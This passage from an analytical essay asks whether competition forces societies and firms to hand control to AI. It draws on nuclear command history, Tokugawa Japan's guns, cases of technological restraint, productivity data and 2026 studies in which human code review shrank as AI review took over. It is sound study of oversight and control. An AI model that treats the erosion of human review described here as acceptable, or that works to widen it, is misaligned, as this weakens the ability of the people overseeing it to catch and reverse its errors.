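Podvig thinks the danger of the best-known false alarm, which Stanislav Petrov dismissed in September 1983, is somewhat exaggerated. He argues that the alarm went up the chain automatically, that other officers would probably have recognised it as false, and that the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command on a warning alone. If he is right, catastrophe was unlikely more because of the whole procedure than because of Petrov's judgement.

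A less famous case is better evidence of how people in general behave. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. About thirty command centres received it, and only one obeyed, because the rest recognised it as a mistake.

They were sceptical partly because Soviet warning systems failed often, so officers had learned to ask whether an alarm made sense. Similarly, Noble's machinists kept their skills because their machines needed constant correction. An AI warning system that had been right for ten years might be safer most of the time, but its operators would have had little practice in doubting it, even if a rule required a human to decide.

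### The statement at Lima

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

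The statement is some evidence against the no-agreement premise, because two rivals publicly accepted the same limit on delegation. But it provides for no inspections or penalties, and it covers only the decision itself, so AI could still interpret the sensor data, estimate the size of an attack and recommend a response. A president with eight minutes and a single recommendation on the screen would keep formal control, like the loan officer who has a minute to sign each draft.

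The promise was also easy to make, since few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them, whatever their rivals do. Three days later Russia, which had not joined the statement, published the 2024 revision of its doctrine. The two texts do not conflict, because a human can decide on the basis of a warning alone.

### Where AI may be harder to restrain

Nuclear command supports a limited form of competitive determinism. Rivalry made large arsenals very likely and shortened the time people had to think, but it left governments room to decide how the weapons worked and who could fire them. How far this applies to AI depends largely on what a slower side can do to protect itself.

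In the nuclear case, governments could give themselves more time to decide. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and hardened silos and submarines let a country respond after an attack. A ship's crew has far less time to stop a missile a few kilometres away. Since 1980 the US Navy has fitted ships with Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched on its automatic mode. Thicker armour or a larger fleet would not give a sailor time to approve each shot. The no-alternative premise is much more plausible there, although people still choose when to turn the gun on and can turn it off.

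AI could make more kinds of fighting more like the Phalanx case. If two air forces or two teams of hackers can both act within seconds, a side that has a person review every action may lose. A slower country would then need some other protection, such as backups that let it restore a network after an attack. Whether such protection works depends on the case. Speed alone isn't enough reason to delegate, since a side can also lose by acting quickly on a false alarm.

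How closely leaders guard their control also depends on the number of decisions involved. A nuclear launch is a single decision that leaders want to keep for themselves. They care much less about who approves each of several thousand drone targets or network intrusions, and they may be glad to hand that work to a machine. Leaders' interest in keeping power probably helped to stop a fully automatic Dead Hand, but it gives less protection against automating decisions lower in the chain of command.

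Agreements would also be harder to check. Satellites can count silos and inspectors can count warheads, but delegation may be only a setting in a program. The same command post could be set to wait for its officers' approval or to fire without it. An observer who saw a system respond in a tenth of a second could infer that nobody had reviewed the response, but a slow response would prove little, because the system might have a faster mode for wartime.

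Perimeter shows how hard it is to find out what such a setting is. More than three decades after the Soviet Union collapsed, and with some of its officials' papers public, specialists still disagree about what Perimeter could do without a human. A government would usually know less than that about a rival's current system, and might delegate control because it suspected the rival already had. The no-agreement premise is therefore stronger for AI in combat than for missiles, whose numbers the two superpowers limited by treaty while they were still enemies.

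## Crux: have societies refused useful technologies and survived?

The superpowers argued for decades over how to control their missiles, but neither gave them up. Historians who doubt competitive determinism look for stronger counterexamples, in which a society turned down a useful technology and came to no great harm. For years their favourite was Japan, which had supposedly abandoned the gun. Determinists also cite Japan, because it adopted Western weapons after foreign warships arrived.

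### Did Japan give up the gun?

By the usual account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and within fifty years guns were common in Japanese armies. Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that after 1637 the Japanese returned to the sword and stopped using guns for more than 200 years. He thought this proved that people can control technology, and that a prosperous, civilised society doesn't need economic growth. *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, praises the story but questions both lessons, partly because Japan at the time was feudal, closed to most foreigners and at peace.

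Japanese historians reply that the Japanese never gave up the gun. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their findings for English readers. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns. But another article of the order mentioned only swords, and the order's main purpose seems to have been to distinguish warriors from commoners by who could wear a sword. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for protecting crops from boar, deer and monkeys. The lord of Kumamoto counted 1,630 village guns in parts of his domain in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the lord's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had grown to 586 by 1836.

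The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, did license gunsmiths and restrict gun sales, and output fell steeply after the middle of the century. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy (2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that the government deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns, and that they did not simply lapse because peace had made guns irrelevant. This partly supports Perrin, since a government did hold back a weapon. But the shoguns had no serious rivals when output fell, because they had defeated the last ones at home by 1615 and no foreign power was threatening them.

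The corrected history is more useful for thinking about AI than Perrin's version because it concerns how people used a technology they kept. For most of the period, villagers treated guns as farm tools and rarely fired at people, even when they rioted. A bank that lets AI estimate risk but not decide loans makes a similar distinction between uses. The villagers' distinction lasted until the 1840s, when fear of masterless samurai and other armed strangers led them to regard guns as weapons again.

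### What the warships changed

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships to the mouth of Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate couldn't stop him, and it fell within fifteen years. The Meiji government that replaced it set out to copy Western armies, factories and schools. Dafoe uses these reforms as an example of military-economic adaptationism, because Japan changed quickly once the pressure returned.

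Yamamura's *Success Illgotten?* (1977) argues that the Japanese government's military aims, and its wars against China and Russia, did much to spread foreign technology through arsenals, state shipyards and state factories. In 1891 the prime minister told parliament that importing steel for weapons was expensive and would be risky in an emergency. Private firms felt less urgency. Mitsui and Mitsubishi, two of the largest business houses, told an official that a steel mill would be too difficult, and the government built one itself. Japan spent about 54 percent of the reparations China paid after the war of 1894–95 on expanding its armed forces and another 33 percent on other, largely military purposes. It built 21 large warships between 1896 and 1905, and 58 in the following decade, with twelve times the total tonnage.

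This is good evidence that fear of rivals drove adoption, but not that Japan would otherwise have lost its independence. Siam also stayed independent, with much less industry, though it lost territory and benefited from lying between British and French colonies.

The shogunate did not survive Japan's long neglect of military technology, but the country did, so whether the refuser survived depends on which one counts as the refuser. Japan defeated Russia in 1905, 52 years after Perry's arrival. It could catch up because Western firms sold it guns and ships and no one conquered it while it was weak. The survival premise holds only if the gap is both large and lasting, and Japan's large gap closed within two generations.

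### Collecting cases of restraint

A single famous case is easy to retell selectively, so a few researchers have tried to collect many. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has made one of the largest collections. He described it in a forum post, under the name MMMaas, as a longlist of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology. He said that many of the cases needed much more study, and that his ratings of how strong the restraint was and how far each case applied to advanced AI were subjective.

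Maas sorts some of the cases by cause in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an overview of the project published on Verfassungsblog. People wove for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Governments abandoned radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

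These cases differ a great deal, and not all of them are refusals. The flying shuttle, for example, went unused because nobody had thought of it. The overview also includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which is roughly the story that Enomoto's historians reject. The list is best treated as leads for historians to check.

A list of 160 refusals shows that societies sometimes refuse technologies, but not how often. Those refusals would be 80 percent of cases if societies had faced similar pressure to adopt 200 technologies, but only 1 percent if they had faced it for 16,000. Maas argues that restraint was more common than the historical record suggests, because people remember the weapons that governments built and forget those they cancelled, or assume that the cancelled ones would never have worked. He is probably right, but his list also leaves out the comparable technologies that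 people adopted.

Nuclear weapons programmes partly avoid this problem because historians can count most of the attempts. By Maas's figures, states undertook or considered 31 to 38 programmes and abandoned most of them. Some of those states had dangerous neighbours. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, and relied on American support for their defence. Sweden, which was neutral, dropped its programme in the 1960s. Ukraine, by contrast, handed over the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia and others, and Russia later invaded. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so nobody knows whether keeping the warheads would have protected Ukraine.

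AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked a narrower question. Its co-founder Katja Grace had argued in a 2022 essay, "Let's think about slowing down AI", that people already hold back from many valuable technologies. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but declined because it would harm others. This rules out oversights such as the flying shuttle. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study, so this collection can't show how often such refusals happen either.

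Jeffrey Heninger completed studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from forgoing challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), also from AI Impacts, covers a form of geoengineering that cools the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. This method might directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits a thousand times as large by mid-century. Climate scientists and environmental groups have largely prevented the research that would show whether it is safe.

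It is less clear that sums on this scale tempted anyone. Rick Korzekwa, drawing lessons from the studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, calls this the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra from them. Russia and China did relax their rules and approve vaccines before Western countries. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, those vaccines were less effective, so the stricter countries didn't lose their lead in medicine by waiting.

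Korzekwa also looked at why the restraint lasted. Regulators are blamed when they approve something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they have reason to be cautious even when caution costs billions. A few scientists can also maintain or end a taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

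### Four modern refusals

The most often cited refusals include biological weapons, human reproductive cloning, supersonic airliners and nuclear power, and they tested the competitive argument to very different degrees.

| Refusal | Was the advantage real? | Did a rival use it? | Could others check? | How long has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Probably, but small for a nuclear power | The Soviet Union built them in secret | Hardly | In the United States, since 1969 |
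| Human cloning | Little for a firm or state | No confirmed case | Only if they knew whom to test | Since 1997 |
| Supersonic airliners | Speed, but not profit | Britain, France and the Soviet Union | Easily | US funding ended in 1971 |
| Nuclear power | Yes, in many countries | France, among others | Easily | In Italy, since a 1987 referendum |

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme before any treaty required it to. Its officials thought germs were slow and unpredictable weapons, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded a programme that at its height employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet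 officials blamed on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its senior officials, said after defecting that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

The Soviet breach supports the no-agreement premise, because the Soviet Union broke a promise that nobody could check. But it counts against the survival premise, because the West was not ruined by going without these weapons for the nearly twenty years that the Soviet Union was building them. Secrecy partly explains Western restraint, since governments that didn't know the size of the Soviet programme had little reason to copy it. Nuclear weapons explain more of it, and a state with no other deterrent might not have been so relaxed.

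Human cloning is weak evidence for either side, because countries have refrained from it without facing a rival that pursued it. Scottish researchers announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Dozens of countries then banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody has credibly claimed to have done it. But the researchers had needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly, and no firm or government stood to gain much from a cloned baby.

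The United States gave up its supersonic airliner while rivals pressed ahead with theirs. President Kennedy backed an American aircraft in June 1963, just after Pan American took options on Concorde, which Britain and France were developing. The Soviet Union was building its own. Supporters of the American aircraft warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation, but Congress cut off the money in 1971 amid worries about cost, noise and pollution. In 1973 the US government banned civil supersonic flight over land, a rule that anyone who heard a sonic boom could help enforce. The Soviet airliner carried passengers for less than a year. Concorde carried them from 1976 to 2003, but airlines operated only 14 of them, while Boeing built more than 1,500 of its slower 747s.

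A determinist can rightly say that the market never favoured supersonic airliners, but this was not obvious in 1963, when the threat of foreign competition helped persuade President Kennedy to back an American one. Congress later rejected the warning about foreign rivals. The warning turned out to be mistaken, and the American aircraft industry prospered.

Nuclear power is the clearest case of countries refusing a useful technology despite the losses. AI Impacts estimates that refusing it has cost some countries $1 billion to $10 billion a year and led to 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum, and Germany shut its last ones in 2023. Their neighbour France kept most of its reactors and sells electricity to Italy, which has made it easier for Italy to do without nuclear power. A bank that keeps its loan officers instead of handing their decisions to AI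 is unlikely to get similar help from a rival bank.

### Which cases count?

A determinist can explain nearly all the cases so far. Cloning offered little advantage. The American ban on supersonic flight may prove only a delay, since President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. Tokugawa Japan was isolated, and Sweden could hope for NATO's help. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they are open to Drago's objection that no outcome could refute the theory.

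Maas's 2026 essay *No True Scotland*, part of a series on technological contingency in his newsletter criticalmaas, takes up this problem. He warns that dismissing awkward cases can make a theory "functionally unfalsifiable", and he criticises the standards people use to decide which past societies were properly technological. For instance, if monumental buildings and standing armies define a civilisation, finding that all civilisations have them is circular. This criticism fairly applies to lists like Barnett and colleagues' comparison of the Aztecs and the Spanish. If civilisations are defined as the societies that outlasted their rivals, the sample contains only winners.

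He focuses most on the view that only societies on the way to the Industrial Revolution count as evidence. Historians disagree about whether coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement made that revolution possible, so we can't use this standard to determine which societies' technology was on the right path. He would consider evidence from a wide range of societies and weigh each case on its merits, though he accepts that recent societies may teach us more about our own.

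Maas is right about exclusions that people invent to save a theory. But Dafoe's theory applies only where competition is intense and prolonged, so leaving out isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan is legitimate. Anyone who does so has to leave out the isolated Aztecs too, and to show that banks or AI developers face that kind of competition.

Refusing a technology can make its advantage look small, so the reply that the advantage was small needs more care. Korzekwa points out that, until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building reactors by a constant fraction. Public opposition and stricter rules then slowed construction, which also slowed the learning that made reactors cheaper. Suppose each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. After five doublings, a reactor costs 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of the original price. If construction stops after two, it still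 costs 64 percent, almost twice as much. Someone who compares prices decades later may conclude that reactors never had much to offer, even though refusal caused part of their high cost. The same problem of neglected alternatives makes different reactor designs hard to compare.

### What would count for each side

Both sides could agree on the conditions for a fair test before looking at how each case turned out. In the most informative cases, people would have measured the technology's advantage before refusing it, a rival would be using it openly, and the refuser would have no protector and no close substitute. If most such refusers collapsed or gave in within a few years, that would support competitive determinism. If many lasted for decades with tolerable losses, that would count against the premise that societies must adopt useful technologies to survive, even if some eventually adopted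 them.

Few known cases come close to meeting all the conditions. The Bronze Age kings who had to have chariots are one, and they support the determinists. Sweden is a fairly close case for the other side, but nobody attacked it. Most modern refusals fail at least one condition, so they show that the survival premise has exceptions but not how well it holds where the pressure is greatest.

Maas sees reasons to expect less restraint with AI than with many earlier technologies. Developers can earn money from AI long before they reach its most advanced forms, and no single institution controls the whole field. Korzekwa likewise expects AI's benefits to be easier for particular firms to capture than those of nuclear power or geoengineering. These are good reasons to doubt that many firms will do without AI, but weaker reasons to expect firms to give up control over it, because a firm that refuses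 to delegate can still use AI.

Japan may again be the closest modern parallel. It has nuclear reactors and tonnes of separated plutonium, but it hasn't built a bomb, even though China, Russia and North Korea have. American protection makes it much easier for Japan to go without one, and international inspectors regularly check that the plutonium stays in civilian use. Inspecting AI would be harder because, as AI Impacts points out, a data centre training an AI system may look just like one updating a search engine.

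## Crux: does competition punish those who keep people in control?

Wars between states are rare, but large numbers of firms compete every day, so economists can examine the survival premise by measuring how far a firm can fall behind its rivals and still survive. If every firm a few percent less efficient than the best soon failed, a bank that paid officers to check an AI system's decisions might not last. But if much less efficient firms can survive, the bank has more choice than "adopt or die" suggests.

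### How much inefficiency a market tolerates

American manufacturing plants can stay in business despite large differences in productivity. In *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, Syverson (2012) compared plants within narrow industries, such as saw blade manufacturing. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets 1.92 times as much output from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th.

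Suppose two saw-blade makers each spend $1 million a year on the same mix of labour, machines, energy and materials. If the weaker one makes 100,000 blades, the stronger makes 192,000. A blade then costs the weaker firm $10 and the stronger firm about $5.20, yet both are in business. Human review would have to be very expensive to put a firm at a disadvantage this large.

Some of the gap is probably due to measurement error or differences in quality, and any snapshot of an industry includes plants that are about to close. But Syverson describes the differences as both large and persistent, and the Becker Friedman Institute quotes him as saying that American manufacturing isn't special in this respect. Markets do select against less productive plants, which are more likely to close, but often as slowly as in the low-advantage rows of the earlier selection example.

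The spread shows how much firms in an industry can differ and still stay in business, but not how much extra cost each firm can afford. A 3 percent rise in costs could ruin a plant that barely breaks even, while one of the best plants could absorb far more.

Inefficient plants survive partly because customers can't easily switch suppliers. Syverson gives the example of manufactured ice, which is much the same everywhere but expensive to transport, so an inefficient plant can keep nearby customers. He found smaller productivity gaps in industries where customers could switch more easily.

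AI could remove some of this protection. Software has no transport costs, and a borrower whose AI assistant can compare forty lenders in a minute is less likely to stay with the nearest bank out of habit. AI might also widen the gap between the best firms and the rest well beyond two to one. But firms can rent the same AI models, so one that falls behind may catch up faster than a factory that has to replace its machines. Productivity data from before AI can't show which effect will be larger.

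Firms also leave useful practices unused despite competition. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 US manufacturing plants and found that differences in management accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, twice as much as information technology did. Competition was one of four influences on how plants were managed, but 40 percent of the variation in management was between plants in the same firm. Competition evidently doesn't make firms adopt better practices quickly across all their plants, even when they already use them in some.

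### Adoption and profit

The US Census Bureau's regular survey of a large sample of businesses found that fewer than 4 percent used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023. On a later, broader question, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. At that rate, the odds that a business uses AI grow quickly, by about 45 percent a year. Still, nearly four in five businesses were operating without it.

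The Census series measures only AI use, so it counts a shop that asks a chatbot to draft an advertisement the same as a lender that lets a system approve loans on its own.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. It covers AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Among respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling up agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The share of all respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI also stayed the same, at 37 percent, although 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive.

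If agents gave large firms a decisive advantage, one might expect more of those firms to see it in their profits. They may see it later, since reorganising a company takes time. The answers are also self-reported, and an organisation that had already failed for lack of AI would not have taken part.

About 6 percent of respondents were what McKinsey calls high performers, meaning they attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. In most business functions they were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling up agents, but they were also more likely to have worked out when a person needs to check an AI model's output. This mildly supports doubts about the no-alternative premise, because the firms that report gaining most from AI seem to plan their human checks more carefully. However, there were only 92 high performers, and working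 out when a person needs to check outputs also means deciding which outputs can go unchecked. The survey covers AI use and, to some extent, supervised action, but not how many firms have removed human review.

### Much more code, a little more software

Programming is the best place to look for an advantage, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

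The gains were smaller at later stages of production. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180 percent more commits, which are saved changes to a program. They worked on about 50 percent more projects and published about 30 percent more releases, the versions meant for users. More new apps appeared in the large app stores, but people's total use of new apps did not increase. The study is observational, and the estimate for releases covers only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool.

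Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort. If the human effort stays the same and the earlier stage produces *x* times as much as before, their estimates imply that this stage produces

*y* = (0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

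times as much. Doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 43 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 59 percent, and even an unlimited amount would add almost nothing to that. They call the model highly stylised, but it fits the figures for autocomplete well.

This weakens the advantage premise for firms that merely use AI, because a rival that writes ten times as much code isn't ten times as hard to compete with. But if people limit output, a firm might get further ahead by removing them from the process. The developers in the study had mostly not done so. Their agents could write a whole set of changes without help, but people still had to review the changes before they became part of the program, so the evidence is about agents working under supervision.

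In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they show how quickly one company let AI lead some of its work, but not that the company gained by reducing supervision.

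### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about the removal of review. It studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the shared program. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

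| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company roughly reached its target after ten months, but AI did not cause all of the increase. He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's effect is a gain of about 46 percent, after allowing for changes that affected every developer in the same month. Two other methods gave smaller and less certain estimates.

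Over the same period, the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, of which people reviewed about 89, there were 310 in April 2026, of which people reviewed about 211. The number that no person reviewed therefore rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99, even though people reviewed more than twice as many as before. Many of the reviews people did were approvals without comment, and the reviewers may have had too little time to judge those changes properly.

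This did the company no obvious harm. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

A company that wanted more output let human review shrink, which supports Hendrycks and Kulveit's account of how delegation happens. This case gives less support to the competitive explanation, because the immediate pressure came from an executive's target, not from a rival taking the company's customers. Managers who want control over their staff may not care how much control their staff have over code, and the target measured output but not the loss of review. He and colleagues measured the combined effect of AI and the changes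 in how people worked with it, so no one can tell how much smaller the gain would have been if the company had hired more reviewers. The company also kept some control, since its engineers could still reverse a bad change.

The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and reports that someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The median gap in review rates between these and AI-written pull requests was about 8 percentage points, but it disappeared once the analysis gave different weight to different contributors. The review rate fell below 30 percent for "fleet operators", roughly the people who run many coding agents at once. But their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in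 use, so they already worked with less review than others.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for a project got such changes approved faster than its core members. Some maintainers may have read the changes without recording a review. Volunteers who run free projects face little risk of bankruptcy, so competition is unlikely to be the main reason they skip review.

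### Slow institutions and fast machines

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably take decades to transform the economy. They say that turning AI methods into products is slower than improving the methods, and that changing organisations to use the products is slower still. Factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and train workers to use many small motors instead of one large steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators and courts will make them careful.

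Narayanan and Kapoor also challenge the premise that there is no alternative to handing over control. People can control a system without approving everything it does, for example by auditing its work, restricting what it can access, and installing automatic cut-outs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's future work to consist of this kind of control, and they think poorly controlled AI will usually make too many mistakes to be good business.

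The flat profit figure in McKinsey's survey and the weak growth in releases both fit this view. The company that He and colleagues studied fits it less well. It took ten months to double its output, but within months of the announcement AI systems were reviewing more of its changes than people were. Organisations may quickly give up a check that slows them down, even when the benefits of AI take longer to arrive.

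The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that review becomes a bottleneck as the work around it speeds up. Suppose a programmer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it. Dropping review cuts the labour from five hours to four, so the same staff can make 25 percent more changes. Now suppose AI reduces the writing to six minutes of a person's time. Dropping review then cuts the labour from 66 minutes to six, so the same staff can make eleven times as many changes. The temptation to drop review is much greater, although review takes no longer than before. A study by He and colleagues found signs of this bottleneck even with review partly automated, since AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than others to get from a first human review to merging.

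However, eleven times as many changes are useful only if someone wants them. Demirer and colleagues found that developers were publishing more new apps, but people were not using more of them. The firm could also have people review only the riskiest tenth of its changes, which would take six minutes per change when averaged across all changes. It would then need 12 minutes of labour per change instead of 66, and would produce half as much as a rival with no review. Whether a firm can survive with half a rival's output depends on the industry, but the manufacturing plants Syverson studied often do.

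Competition can also punish firms for having too little control, because faults can be expensive enough to reverse the advantage. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, started using incorrectly installed software and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Investors rescued it within days, and a competitor took it over the following year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that no second technician had checked the installation. Nobody could have approved each trade at that speed, but a person could have checked the software beforehand, and an automatic limit on losses could have stopped the trading.

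One disaster doesn't show that careful firms usually win. A trading firm discovers its losses within the hour, but a bank that lends badly may look more successful than its rivals for years before borrowers default. Where faults take that long to appear, competition may reward firms for removing review at first and punish them only after careful firms have lost customers or copied them.

### A race in the laboratory

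Firms might drop safeguards because they fear falling behind, whether or not the market would punish them for being slower. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race between rival companies developing a technology. They recruited participants online and paired them as rivals, and 340 participants completed the experiment.

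In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Players also earned more in every round by choosing Unsafe, whatever their rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied shared it.

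Only a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both treatments. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later. The researchers had also expected a separate test of players' appetite for risk to predict their choices, but it didn't.

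The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. Players tended to copy each other. In one of the statistical models, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the fullest model, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and did not reach it without an adjustment for players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

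The rules also made a small lead extremely valuable, whereas few businesses lose half their income because a competitor is slightly ahead. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, including half the prize. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a Safe rival wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 units if no setback occurs. Even in the 90 percent treatment, the risk of a setback from that one choice is only 10 percent, so the player can expect about 99 units.

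Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that rivalry caused the Unsafe choices. Players might have chosen the faster, better-paid option even without a rival. They also had no way to make an agreement, and no AI system or human reviewer was involved. The experiment is some evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, which would help explain how fear of a race can spread, but it provides little evidence about whether a firm that keeps people in control would fail.

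### The missing comparison

None of these studies follows similar firms that differ in how much people review AI, to see which survive. A researcher could compare lenders or software companies of the same size and age that use the same AI models, where some have kept staff who can check and reverse the system's decisions and others have removed them. The study would record costs, faults, market share and closures over at least five years.

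Simply comparing the profits of firms that keep human review with those of firms that don't could mislead, because firms choose whether to keep it. A prosperous bank may keep its loan officers because it can afford them, which would make review look more profitable than it is. Cases where an outside rule determines which firms use review would be better evidence. For example, if a regulator required human review only at lenders above a certain size, researchers could compare lenders just above the threshold with those just below it.

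The study would also have to be large. If 20 percent of firms without review close within five years, a researcher would need about 1,100 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 25 percent among firms with review. Many industries don't have enough firms, and few firms publish how much of their AI's work people check.

If firms that kept human review went out of business much more often than firms without it, the survival premise would hold in that industry. If they lost some customers but failed no more often, competition would favour delegation without forcing it. If firms without review made more sales for three years and then failed because of accumulated faults, a study that ended before those failures would have reached the wrong conclusion.

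Capable AI agents have been in wide use for less than two years, so nobody can have five-year results yet, but existing business statistics could give an earlier sign. If less productive firms began to close at a much higher rate in the industries where AI had spread furthest, inefficient firms would be finding it harder to survive, and keeping costly human review would look riskier.

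## Crux: can AI developers hold back while rivals press on?

It will take years to find out whether banks or software companies that keep people in control fail more often than others. The companies that build AI offer a quicker test of a different premise, that rivals cannot hold back. They are few, they compete for the same customers, and in 2026 the heads of the largest ones said they wanted to slow down. If the premise is true, these companies should have carried on as before anyway.

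### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic once promised to hold back alone if necessary. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

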